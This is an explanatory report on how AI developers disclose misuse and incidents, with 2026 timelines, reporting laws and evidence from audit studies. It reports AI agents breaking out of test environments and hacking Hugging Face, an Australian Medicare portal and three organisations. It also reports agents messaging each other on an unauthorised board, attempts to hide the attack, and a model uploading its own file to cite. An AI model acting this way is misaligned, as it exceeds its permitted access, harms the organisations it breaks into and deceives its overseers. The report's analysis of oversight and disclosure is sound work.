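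Developers with two ways of finding misuse could estimate how much they miss. Suppose automated software finds 60 cases, investigators working separately find 40, and 12 cases are on both lists. The software caught 12 of the investigators' 40 cases, or 30%. If it also caught 30% of all cases, there were 60/0.3 = 200 in total. The two methods together found 88, so they missed 112. Ecologists use this technique to estimate the size of animal populations.

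The estimate would be too low if both methods tend to catch the same careless people, but it would still be more informative than a list of cases. A developer would need to publish only three numbers for outsiders to calculate the estimate, and none of them would identify a user or reveal how to carry out an attack.

### How outsiders grade disclosure

The Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 index has 37 indicators in six areas. Seven experts read the evidence and graded each company in each area, using whatever weights they thought right, and the institute averaged their grades. The institute gathered evidence up to 3 June, so the grades don't reflect Anthropic's September report.

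| Company | Overall | Information sharing | Risk assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | C | B− | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | B− | C+ |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D− | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D | F |
| xAI | F | D | D− |
| DeepSeek | F | D− | F |
| Mistral | F | D− | F |

No company got a lower grade for information sharing than it got overall, and most got a higher one. Either the experts graded disclosure more generously than other areas, or companies find it easier to publish information than to meet the institute's standards for safety. A good disclosure grade is therefore weak evidence that a company's models are safe.

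Three of the companies, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, are Chinese. The reviewers considered Z.ai more transparent than the other two, but praised Alibaba Cloud for disclosing more than its peers about its models' tendency to behave in unintended ways. They found no published safety framework from any of the three. Companies outside China also received low grades. The French company Mistral came last, and the American company xAI also failed.

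DeepSeek and Mistral release models with open weights, so anyone can download a copy and run it privately. Developers can't monitor those copies, so they could write a threat report like Anthropic's only about their own hosted services. The exploit_agent program used some models that ran locally, and their developers would have had no record of the attack. Open-weight developers therefore can't be expected to report some misuse, but they should still publish safety tests, which matter more for a model that its developer can't withdraw.

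The information-sharing grade is a rough measure of the disclosure norm because only two of its ten indicators, on incident reporting and extreme risks, deal directly with telling others about dangers. Others cover whether a company publishes the standing instructions it gives its models, has signed up to international commitments, supports safety regulation or endorsed a public statement on superintelligence in October 2025. A company could publish every test result and still lose marks for disagreeing with that statement.

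Another indicator is whether the company answered the institute's survey. Five companies did, and they took the top five places overall. More responsible companies may be more willing to answer questions, but answering also earned credit directly and gave the experts more evidence. That one indicator could account for the gap between Z.ai, which answered and scored 0.88 points, and Alibaba Cloud, which did not answer and scored 0.87.

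Changes over time are also hard to interpret. OpenAI's overall grade fell from C+ in the previous edition to C, but the institute had since added indicators on safety incidents and military use. The lower grade could reflect worse conduct, the new indicators or both.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index instead uses a checklist of specific items, so another researcher could repeat the scoring and see exactly where a company lost a point. But a vague description of a test can score as high on a checklist as a rigorous one. The institute's experts can tell the two apart, but their individual grades are confidential. If one expert gave a company an A and another gave it a C, readers would see a B and not know that the experts disagreed.

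## How fast must incidents be reported, and how fast are they?

Developers decide when to publish a system card or a threat report. Reporting an incident is more urgent, because someone outside the company may not know that their system needs repair. In 2026, AI agents (models that carry out tasks on computers by themselves) broke into several outside organisations' systems during tests run by the agents' developers. California and the European Union set deadlines for reporting some incidents, but those deadlines apply to few of these break-ins, and the reports go to regulators rather than victims.

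### The record in 2026

The best-documented cases are an attack on Hugging Face (a platform where developers share AI models), a breach of an Australian government website that publishes Medicare statistics, and three breaches by Anthropic's models. The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face attack (August 2026), TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026) and The Tribune's *Anthropic reports its AI models breached production systems of three organizations*.

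| Incident | Happened | Developer found it | Victim told | Public told | Who told the public first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI's agents) | 11–13 July | 20 July | Already knew | 16 July | Hugging Face |
| Medicare statistics portal (OpenAI's agent) | 18 June | 11 August | 10 September | 24 September | Australia's prime minister |
| Three organisations (Anthropic's models) | From April | 24 July | 27 July | 30 July | Anthropic |

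Four days after Hugging Face announced that it had been attacked, OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible. After OpenAI disclosed its part on 21 July, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three in which Claude had reached the open internet and broken into a real organisation. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation with no internet access. Neither Anthropic nor the victims had noticed the break-ins, according to O'Neill and Ghaffary, in *Anthropic AI models hacked 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*.

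The Australian government complained that OpenAI took 84 days to report the Medicare breach. Anthropic's earliest breach happened no later than 30 April and went unreported for at least 88 days. The companies differed mainly in how quickly they reported breaches after discovering them. Anthropic told the affected organisations within three days, while OpenAI took 30 days.

OpenAI had more data to search, which may explain some of the gap. Its review covered 50 petabytes, and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", as CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports. But a company can report one confirmed break-in while still looking for others, so the size of the review is a better excuse for slow discovery than for slow notification.

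Some incidents became public only because outsiders reported them. In early September Reuters revealed that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a dormant German wiki in the spring, and that OpenAI officials had known and decided not to disclose it. The company said the episode wasn't a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. It also acknowledged an intrusion into RubyGems, a repository of software packages, only after others had reported it, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*.

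Delays were also long for cases that OpenAI published voluntarily. On 16 September it released reports on six incidents, and Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* lists when the company discovered them. It had found one on 9 August, 38 days before publication, and another on 9 July, 69 days before. It had known about several others since 25 May, 114 days before. In one of those, a model had the right answer to a question about lakes but needed a web page to cite, so it uploaded its own file to the internet and cited that. This appears to be the case that The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* dates to October 2025, which would mean the public learned of it about eleven months after it happened.

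### The Medicare breach

On 23 November, the Australian government released in parliament almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that show how the warning was passed on. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* used them to build a timeline.

OpenAI asked an internal agent that lacked the usual safeguards of a public model to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at around 4 or 5 a.m. on 19 June, Australian time. It was still 18 June in California, so most reports give that date. WBOI's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026) gives 18 July, apparently by mistake.

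The agent read public and non-public files, including aggregate statistics and internal file names. No patient records appear to have been affected, and the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the information "not particularly sensitive". He compared the break-in to climbing a low fence, but was concerned that the agent had done it without being asked.

OpenAI found the breach during the review that followed the Hugging Face attack. Its security team had documented the case by 12 August, but the company didn't contact Services Australia for another four weeks. OpenAI attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

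The email arrived at 2.42 a.m. on Thursday 10 September, in a mailbox for security tips from the public. It said a model had found a "security vulnerability" that let it run commands on the server without an account or password. The model had read parts of internal program files and settings, listed files, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI offered a briefing and supporting evidence.

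That message is useful to a technician, but it was easy to mistake for one of the many warnings that security researchers send such mailboxes about flaws someone could exploit. OpenAI was reporting a flaw that its own agent had already exploited. An agency warned of a flaw mainly needs to fix it, but after a break-in it also has to check what the intruder did, preserve records and tell ministers.

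OpenAI already had an *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* for flaws it finds in other people's software. The policy covers when the company may go public, such as when the software maker gives permission or attackers are already using the flaw, and it sets no strict timetable. Whether or not staff followed it here, it is usually meant for a researcher's discovery, not a break-in for which the researcher's employer is responsible.

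Nobody at Services Australia saw the email for almost 36 hours. Once staff had read it, the response went like this:

| Date (September) | What happened |
|---|---|
| Friday 11 | Cybersecurity staff find the email in a daily check of the mailbox |
| Monday 14 | They begin testing whether the flaw is real |
| Tuesday 15 | They confirm it, tell the Australian Signals Directorate (the digital intelligence agency) and take the portal offline |
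| Thursday 17 | They brief advisers to the responsible minister, Katy Gallagher |
| Saturday 19 | The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute hear about it |
| Tuesday 22 | OpenAI gives officials a technical briefing |
| Thursday 24 | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese tells the public |

OpenAI's choice of mailbox directly caused less than two days of delay. Most of the delay inside government came later, because staff had rated the incident "low" in impact and passed it up through routine channels. One official planned to mention it to the minister's office at a "regular catchup". A different first message might have changed the low rating. OpenAI could also have telephoned, because it had a team in Australia, which the Signals Directorate contacted for more information.

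Albanese called both the delay and the manner of the notification unacceptable, and spoke to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The government's own systems had missed the breach, and without OpenAI's email the government might never have learned of it. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Albanese said an inquiry would examine why those systems missed it.

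The public got a vaguer account than Services Australia did. OpenAI's statement to the press mentioned "activity involving several Australian government websites" and actions the company "did not intend". Only the private email, which ABC News later obtained, described a server carrying out the agent's instructions. The government's first account was also incomplete. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reported that Marles said the agent's dealings with three other Australian websites seemed "entirely normal". That is hard to reconcile with the later documents, which describe a failed attempt to get non-public data from one of those websites.

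The government also wanted some secrecy. On 18 September a member of Gallagher's staff noticed that OpenAI had started publishing incident reports and worried that the Medicare case might be next. Garrett McDonald, the head of information security at Services Australia, replied that he would ask OpenAI to agree to publish nothing without mutual consent. Officials had good reasons to wait a few days while technicians looked for further damage. But the portal had been offline since 15 September, so disclosure could no longer have helped an attacker get into it, and the remaining delay mostly gave officials time to prepare.

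### The deadlines OpenAI set itself

OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* on 16 September, six days after its email to Australia. Misalignment is model behaviour that conflicts with the model's intended goals, instructions or safety limits. The framework is voluntary. According to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*, OpenAI admitted that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc" and that it had often held cases back until it could publish several together or include them in a new system card.

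Any employee can now flag an incident. Safety and alignment staff then investigate it, decide whether to disclose it and put it on one of three tracks, which Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes:

- Cases that need little further work, which OpenAI aims to publish within six business days
- Cases that need a minor investigation, which it aims to publish within 12 business days
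- Complex cases, including those where OpenAI may have to notify someone outside the company, which have no fixed timetable

The third track covers the incidents where fast reporting matters most. According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior*, OpenAI said the Hugging Face attack would have gone on this track. The Medicare breach presumably would have too. A report about a model hiding a mistake in a training exercise could therefore be due in six days, while a report about a model breaking into a government server would have no deadline.

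Gulf News gives the length of the deadlines but not the event that starts them, which could change the due date by weeks. Suppose a researcher notices a fault on a Monday and flags it a week later, and investigators take another two weeks to choose a track. If a deadline of six business days ran from discovery, the report would be due on the Tuesday of the second week. If it ran from the choice of track, the company could report three weeks later and still meet its target.

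The deadlines also apply to publication. A company can tell a victim privately on the first day and publish weeks later, as is normal in coordinated disclosure. OpenAI would have dealt with Australia's main complaint by promising to telephone the owner of a breached system within, say, two days of confirming the breach, whatever it decided about publication.

The framework improves on waiting for a suitable occasion to publish. OpenAI now says it will publish cases before it has fully fixed the behaviour, and that each report will include any harm and how the company discovered the problem. Outsiders could then measure delays, as they already can from the discovery dates in the first six reports. But OpenAI cautions that the reports describe individual cases, so outsiders can't use them to work out how often its models misbehave.

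### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since 1 January 2026. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) explains that the act covers developers that have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model. These developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

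The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. Unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and loss of control count only if they kill or injure someone. The definition also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model that deceives its developer to get around safety controls. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with SB 53 and the EU's rules, sets the threshold for catastrophic risk at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from one incident.

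New York's RAISE Act will require faster reporting. Governor Kathy Hochul announced in December 2025 that the law would require developers to report an incident to the state within 72 hours of determining that it had occurred. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". A code of practice, which companies can sign to show how they comply, sets deadlines of five days for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 days for reporting serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that these periods start when the developer becomes aware of the incident,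 and that OpenAI has signed the whole code.

| Rule | Deadline | Who receives the report | Maximum fine | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services | $1 million per violation | Since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours from determining that an incident occurred | State government | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | From January 2027 |
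| EU, AI Act and code of practice | 5 or 15 days from awareness, depending on the harm | AI Office and national authorities | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| OpenAI's own framework | 6 or 12 business days, none for complex cases | The public | None | Since September 2026 |

California's fine is small for the companies it covers. It applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so the maximum for one violation is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue. As a share of revenue, the European fine could be at least 15 times as large.

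The reports these laws require go mostly to officials. The Next Web says European reports are not made public. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law, but requires the Office of Emergency Services to publish an anonymised summary each year, starting in 2027. So outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI or Anthropic has filed a report about any of the 2026 break-ins. Confidentiality may make companies more candid with the state, but it does little to help other developers learn from what went wrong, which was an aim of the 2022 joint statement.

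### Which rules would have covered the Medicare breach?

SB 53 probably did not require a report. Nobody was hurt, and reading aggregate health statistics falls far short of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A report could still have been required if the agent had deceived OpenAI, but the public accounts only describe it getting around Australia's controls.

The Hugging Face attack is a closer case. The agents escaped from OpenAI's own test environment, and The Korea Times reports that they tried to hide what they had done. If OpenAI's lawyers judged that to be deception aimed at the company's controls, a report was due by 4 August, 15 days after OpenAI identified its agents. The law therefore seems more likely to require a report when a model deceives its developer than when it breaks into a stranger's computer.

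Every three months, large developers must also send California a summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. OpenAI could have mentioned the Medicare incident in that summary as a warning sign. But a quarterly summary is too slow to help someone fix a security flaw in a server, and it would have gone to California's government rather than Australia's.

The five-day European deadline looks more relevant, since the Medicare breach was a cybersecurity breach. It is less clear that the breach was "serious", because the Australian government rated its impact as low. OpenAI could also argue that an internal model breaking into an Australian website does not concern the EU. If the deadline did apply, the company owed the AI Office a report by about 17 August. New York's 72-hour deadline would have fallen around 14 August if it had been in force and the breach had qualified.

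| If the deadline applied | Report due | Days before OpenAI's email to Australia |
|---|---|---|
| New York, 72 hours | 14 August | 27 |
| EU, 5 days | 16–17 August | 24–25 |
| California, 15 days | 26 August | 15 |

Under any of these rules, even a timely report would have gone to an American or European regulator, which would then have had to pass it on. A duty to tell the owner of the breached system would be simpler, and no one would first have to decide whether the harm was catastrophic.

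OpenAI's proposal to extend California's SB 53, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, would require developers to monitor models in training or testing for conduct that could "bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise confidential information. The Medicare breach fits this description quite well, although the company could dispute whether aggregate statistics and file names are confidential.

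All the deadlines start only when the developer knows about the incident, so a company that doesn't check its records has nothing to report. Monitoring would help with this. Of the 84 days before OpenAI's email, 54 passed before it discovered the breach, and no reporting deadline would have shortened that period. A strict deadline with no duty to search could make developers less willing to look for incidents. But monitoring, which the passage Engadget quotes calls for, would not by itself have made OpenAI contact Australia any sooner after 11 August.

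In November, Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack under public nuisance law and California's law against unfair business practices, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The lawsuit is mainly about how OpenAI secured and monitored its tests, so it won't necessarily settle how soon a developer must disclose an incident.

### Federal action and the White House accord

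Congress does not appear to have set a national deadline for reporting AI incidents. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI is working on ways for developers to tell the US government about safety, security and misalignment incidents, but these are proposals.

On 29 September, five days after Albanese's announcement, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a voluntary White House accord. The Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) describes commitments on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. These could improve reporting, since an auditor might ask what happened to an incident that staff had flagged in August. But none of the three sets a deadline for warning victims, and the accord is not legally enforceable.

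### Early notice or a finished investigation?

Other governments saw that they could face a delay like the one in the Medicare case. On 13 October K. Shanmugam, Singapore's coordinating minister for national security, said that his country and others had asked the main AI companies to share details of incidents immediately. Two days later, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, replied that OpenAI contacts an affected organisation "immediately" once it is confident that it has identified an incident, and that it should have been much faster with Australia (The Straits Times, *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency*). He did not commit to a number of days, and said OpenAI was waiting to see whether Singapore would set one.

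If the reporting period starts "once we are confident", the company decides when it starts. OpenAI had documented the Medicare breach by 12 August and might reasonably have said that it was still gaining confidence on 9 September. A deadline would be easier to check if it ran from a recorded event, such as the first internal report that names an outside victim.

Lehane defended flexibility by saying that governments want different things. Some would like a thorough analysis, and others want to know as soon as the company does. Early warnings have a real drawback, though. OpenAI used AI to flag material for human reviewers, and many of those flags must have been false alarms. If it had forwarded every flag, agencies would have wasted time on the false alarms and might have started to ignore the mailbox.

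How certain a company should be depends on what waiting costs. Suppose checking a false alarm costs the recipient $5,000, and each day that a real hole stays open carries an expected cost of $1,000. If an investigation would take 30 days, and p is the probability that the incident is real, warning at once is cheaper when:

30 × 1,000 × p > 5,000 × (1 − p)

The company should therefore send the warning whenever p is above one in seven, even if the warning will probably turn out to be wrong. If an open hole costs only $50 a day, p has to be above 77%. The figures are invented, but they suggest that a company should need much less certainty to warn a hospital than to warn the owner of an abandoned wiki.

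The Medicare case is an argument for early notice. The hole in the portal stayed open while OpenAI investigated, and anyone else could have found it. Services Australia ran its own tests before it acted, so OpenAI's four weeks of checking did not save the agency that work. If OpenAI had written on 12 August and the agency had taken as long to respond, the portal would have gone offline about four weeks earlier. OpenAI's findings were still useful. Gallagher said the government wasn't confident it knew what the agent had done until the technical briefing on 22 September.

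A developer can give both kinds of notice by sending a short warning first and a fuller account later. Anthropic came close to this when it told the organisations three days after finding the breaches and published three days after that, while its testing partner, Irregular, was still investigating. The first message needs little more than the affected system, the time of the break-in, what the agent seems to have done and who to call. The developer should also say plainly that its own model was responsible, because Services Australia had to find this in a message about a vulnerability.

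Publication can wait longer than notification, especially while a flaw is unfixed. Lehane said OpenAI names affected organisations only if they agree, and otherwise publishes a general account. That seems fair to a small company that did nothing wrong, but it is less satisfactory when the victim is a government agency, which may want to hide its weak security from the people whose data it holds.

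### What outside investigators added

The developer's and the victim's accounts both come from organisations with something to lose. Two outside groups also investigated the Hugging Face attack: METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do, and Redwood Research, which studies how to control them. They published their reports on 26 August, alongside OpenAI's, according to Fortune's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

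According to METR's report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the roughly 1,200 agents were supposed to be isolated from each other, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's scoring program worked, not to steal the answers.

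That conclusion matters for prevention, because a developer that thought its agents were after the answers might lock the answers away and leave the scoring program within reach. Readers might also have doubted the conclusion if it had come from OpenAI alone, since "they were trying to understand the test" sounds milder than "they were trying to cheat".

The reports appeared 37 days after OpenAI identified its agents, so an investigation like METR's would not fit within California's 15-day deadline, let alone New York's 72-hour one. Short deadlines will produce first reports that are incomplete and sometimes wrong. This is a reason to require a second report and to treat an early count of agents or victims as provisional.

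Limited access also limits how independent outside investigators can be. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four groups, including METR, to assess its models from inside the company, and presented the agreements as a way to meet its commitments under the White House accord. In the newsletter post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi welcomes the choice of groups but argues that they are getting less than the employee-level access Altman pledged in September.

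One of the four, Apollo Research, will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months. They will check, among other things, whether models have tried to undermine the company's safeguards during internal use, which could reveal unreported incidents. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its two public reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. If an employee mentions an incident in conversation, Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

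## Does publishing findings reduce harm?

A published finding reduces harm only if someone acts on it. The developer might fix the fault because publicity puts pressure on it to act quickly. If so, we would expect it to fix public faults sooner than similar ones reported privately. Rival developers and security teams might also apply the lesson. Evidence of this would include a changed safeguard, or a defender catching an intruder by searching for a published internet address. Customers or regulators might stop accepting a product, and their purchasing rules or laws might then cite the finding.

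A company that fixes a fault after newspapers report it may already have been working on the fix. To rule this out, researchers need to know what happened to similar faults that nobody publicised, and very few studies include that comparison.

### Naming the makers of biased software

The closest direct test concerns software that guesses from a photograph whether a person is male or female. In May 2017 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested products from Microsoft, IBM and Face++ (made by the Chinese company Megvii) on photographs of parliamentarians, roughly balanced between men and women and between lighter and darker skin. All three products made the most mistakes on women with darker skin. The researchers sent their audit, Gender Shades, to the companies on 19 December 2017 with the company names removed, then published it with the names included in February 2018.

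In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added Amazon and Kairos. The "gap" below is a product's highest error rate for any group minus its lowest.

| Company | Named in the first audit? | Overall error, 2017 | Overall error, 2018 | Gap, 2017 | Gap, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |
| Face++ | Yes | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |
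| IBM | Yes | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 6.6% | Not tested | 22.5 points |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 8.7% | Not tested | 31.4 points |

All three named companies had released new versions, and their error rates on darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. The two unnamed companies performed much as the named ones had a year earlier.

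Nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so they might have improved as well, which weakens the comparison. In the table, the named companies narrowed their gaps by 22 points on average. If Amazon had done the same, its gap in 2017 would have been about 54 points, and its software would have misclassified more than half of darker-skinned women, which is worse than chance. Kairos's gap would have been 45 points, larger than any the first audit found. General progress in the industry is therefore unlikely to explain the whole difference, though it could explain some of it.

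The named companies also differed from the others in ways unrelated to publicity. Buolamwini and Gebru had picked them partly for their market share, while Kairos, one of the unnamed companies, was a small firm with less money to spend on new data. The named companies had also seen the results seven weeks before the public did. IBM released its new version after 66 days, Microsoft after 189 and Face++ after 190. If those periods run from the private notice, as the dates suggest, IBM finished two weeks after publication and probably did much of the work beforehand. The prospect of publication may have mattered as much as publication itself. No company in the study received results that it knew would stay private, so the study can't separate the effect of learning the results from that of public exposure.

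Another possibility is that the companies tuned their products to the test. They didn't have the audit's photographs, but the published audit explained how to assemble a similar set. IBM did so and reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, while Raji and Buolamwini measured 16.97%. IBM counted only cases in which its software was at least 99% confident. A company that chooses its own scoring rule can report a much better result for the same product.

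Kairos knew about the audit. Its founder responded publicly and said the issue mattered to him personally as a minority founder, yet its software still misclassified 22.5% of darker-skinned women. One small company proves little, and it may have needed more time, but the case counts against the idea that rivals will fix a fault simply because they have read about it.

### What happened after the second audit

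Amazon was first named in the second audit, so its later behaviour is a useful check on the first result. *Saving Face* (2020) reports that Amazon and Microsoft both released updated software after the audits that named them. When the researchers tested several tasks, both companies had their smallest disparities in gender classification, the task on which auditors had publicly criticised them. Companies covered by earlier audits also had smaller disparities than the others on a new set of celebrity photographs. The improvements therefore weren't confined to the original pictures, and Amazon's response makes it harder to attribute the first result to the auditors' choice of companies.

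The same tests suggest the effect was narrow. The researchers warn that audits may push companies to improve performance only on the task and groups the auditors examined. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 algorithms, most of the industry, on a different task: checking whether two photographs show the same person. Depending on the algorithm, false matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white ones. A false match can lead police to the wrong person, so it could do more harm than a wrong guess about gender.

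Shareholders who wanted Amazon to stop selling face recognition to the police cited Gender Shades in a letter, and several American cities restricted or banned the technology. In June 2020, IBM left the market, and Amazon and Microsoft suspended sales to police. These steps probably prevented more harm than a better gender classifier would have, but it is uncertain how much the audit contributed because the companies acted during nationwide protests over racial equity.

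In response to the audit, IBM built a more varied collection of faces to address one group's high error rate. It took the photographs from the website Flickr, whose users had never agreed to appear in a face-recognition dataset, so the fix compromised other people's privacy.

All of this evidence concerns outsiders who published findings against companies, whereas the 2022 joint statement asked developers to publish findings about themselves. An outsider chooses an embarrassing fault, names the company and can repeat the test, but a developer reporting on itself can choose a mild fault and has often fixed it already. Twitter's case is closer to self-disclosure. Its automatic picture-cropping software was more likely to keep white faces in view. According to *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025), outside researchers and Twitter's own team both confirmed the bias, and Twitter acknowledged it publicly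 and stopped using the tool for most images. But a company willing to publish such a finding is probably also willing to act on it, so Twitter might have made the change without publishing.

### How software vendors respond to disclosure

Security researchers have argued for decades about whether to publish flaws in ordinary software, and they have more data than AI researchers do. Supporters of immediate publication say it forces the vendor to release a patch, an update that removes the flaw. Opponents say it leaves users defenceless until the patch is released.

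*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) found that vendors release patches sooner when a flaw is disclosed publicly. On any given day, a vendor that had not yet released a patch was about two and a half times as likely to do so once the flaw was public. An earlier version of the work also found that vendors moved faster when the disclosure came from CERT/CC, a well-known coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, so the publisher's standing may matter.

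The software blog The Shape of Code (2016) replotted the team's data and questioned the popular belief that public disclosure makes vendors hurry. A plot and a statistical model can give different results when the publicly and privately disclosed flaws differ to begin with. Suppose a researcher reports a flaw privately and the vendor patches it in 40 days. Another researcher publishes a flaw that is harder to fix, with no warning, and the vendor takes 60 days. The public flaw took longer to patch, but it might have taken 100 days if it had stayed private. How well the model corrects for this depends on how well it measures difficulty, which outsiders can rarely see. The claim that disclosure speeds up patches is plausible and has some support, but the evidence is weaker than a randomised trial would provide.

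Publishing findings may reduce harm partly because it costs vendors money. A 2005 study by Telang and Wattal found that vendors lose market value when someone discloses a flaw in their products.

### How attackers respond

A faster patch is little use if disclosure also brings many more attacks. *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?* (Arora, Nandkumar and Telang, 2006) counted attacks on 14 honeypots, decoy computers that nobody uses for real work, so nearly all their traffic is suspicious. It matched 58 days of traffic, spread over about a year from November 2002, against 328 known flaws.

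Their reasoning starts from an attacker who wants to make a profit. In simplified form, an attack is worthwhile when:

cost of the exploit < attempts × (value of a success × share of computers still open − cost of an attempt)

Suppose an attacker can make 1,000 attempts at 50 cents each, a success is worth $50, and 5% of computers have the flaw. The attacker would make $2,000 before the cost of finding and exploiting the flaw. If that cost is $3,000 while the flaw is secret, the attacker doesn't bother. Then the vendor releases a patch. The attacker can now write an exploit for $300 by studying what the patch changes, so the attack becomes profitable. It stops being profitable once users have patched about 68% of the vulnerable computers. The patch therefore causes a burst of attacks, followed by a decline.

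Arora and colleagues found this pattern for flaws that had been secret until the vendor patched them. When a flaw was already public, a patch reduced attacks, although they gradually rose again later. Attacks on secret flaws rose slowly until publication and then fell quickly, perhaps because users took precautions. Some attackers evidently knew about these flaws before publication, so secrecy did not prevent attacks.

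The results for secret flaws rest on few cases, because only 38 of the 328 flaws were secret at the start and five at the end. Honeypots also miss attacks aimed at a particular organisation. They record attempts rather than damage, and one successful attack on a hospital does more harm than a thousand failed attempts on patched computers.

How someone publishes a flaw also matters. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compared full disclosure of flaws with limited disclosure. Full disclosure made attacks spread faster and reach more targets, and it raised the risk of an early first attack. A summary on a Temple University course page, apparently of the same study, adds that the total volume of attacks did not change. The attacks came earlier, and the flaw stopped being useful to attackers sooner. Early attacks are likely to be worse for users, because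 fewer will have installed the patch. This doesn't contradict the honeypot study, which compared flaws before and after publication, not two ways of publishing.

### What carries over to AI models

Publishing findings probably puts pressure on AI developers as it does on software vendors, since they also have customers, investors and reputations. Warning the developer first is probably useful in AI too. Arora, Telang and Xu concluded in an economic analysis that neither permanent secrecy nor instant publication is best, and that a deadline can push a vendor to finish its patch. A tester who finds a way around a chatbot's safeguards can set the same kind of deadline.

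A software vendor depends on millions of users to install an update, which is why attacks continue for weeks. But when an AI developer changes a model that runs on its own servers, every user gets the new version at once. If the fix works, the share of computers still open in the formula above drops to zero in an afternoon. For a model whose weights anyone can download, the share may never fall much, because the developer can't change the copies that people already have.

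A fix to a model is also less certain to work than a fix to ordinary software. A programmer can often find the faulty line of code and test that its replacement behaves correctly. A model gives harmful answers with some probability, and training it to refuse one wording of a request may leave many others that still work. A developer could truthfully report that it had fixed a published prompt while users kept getting the same answers with slightly different prompts. The improvement that followed the face-analysis audits was similarly narrow.

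Attacks are also easier, because anyone can copy a prompt from a web page, whereas exploiting a software flaw used to take skill. But a developer of a hosted model can see every attempt, which the operators of honeypots could not. Developers therefore already have the data for a much better version of the 2006 study. They could count how often people tried a trick each day before and after its publication, and how often they succeeded.

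Some older results about software may need updating now that attackers use AI. The exploit_agent program already derived exploits from security updates automatically. Such automation presumably lowers the cost of the exploit in the formula, so the burst of attacks after a patch may now start sooner and be larger.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

Threat reports are supposed to reduce harm mainly by informing other defenders. The best-known example is Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025). Anthropic said that attackers had used Claude against technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. It attributed the campaign with "high confidence" to a Chinese state-sponsored group and estimated that AI had done 80–90% of the work.

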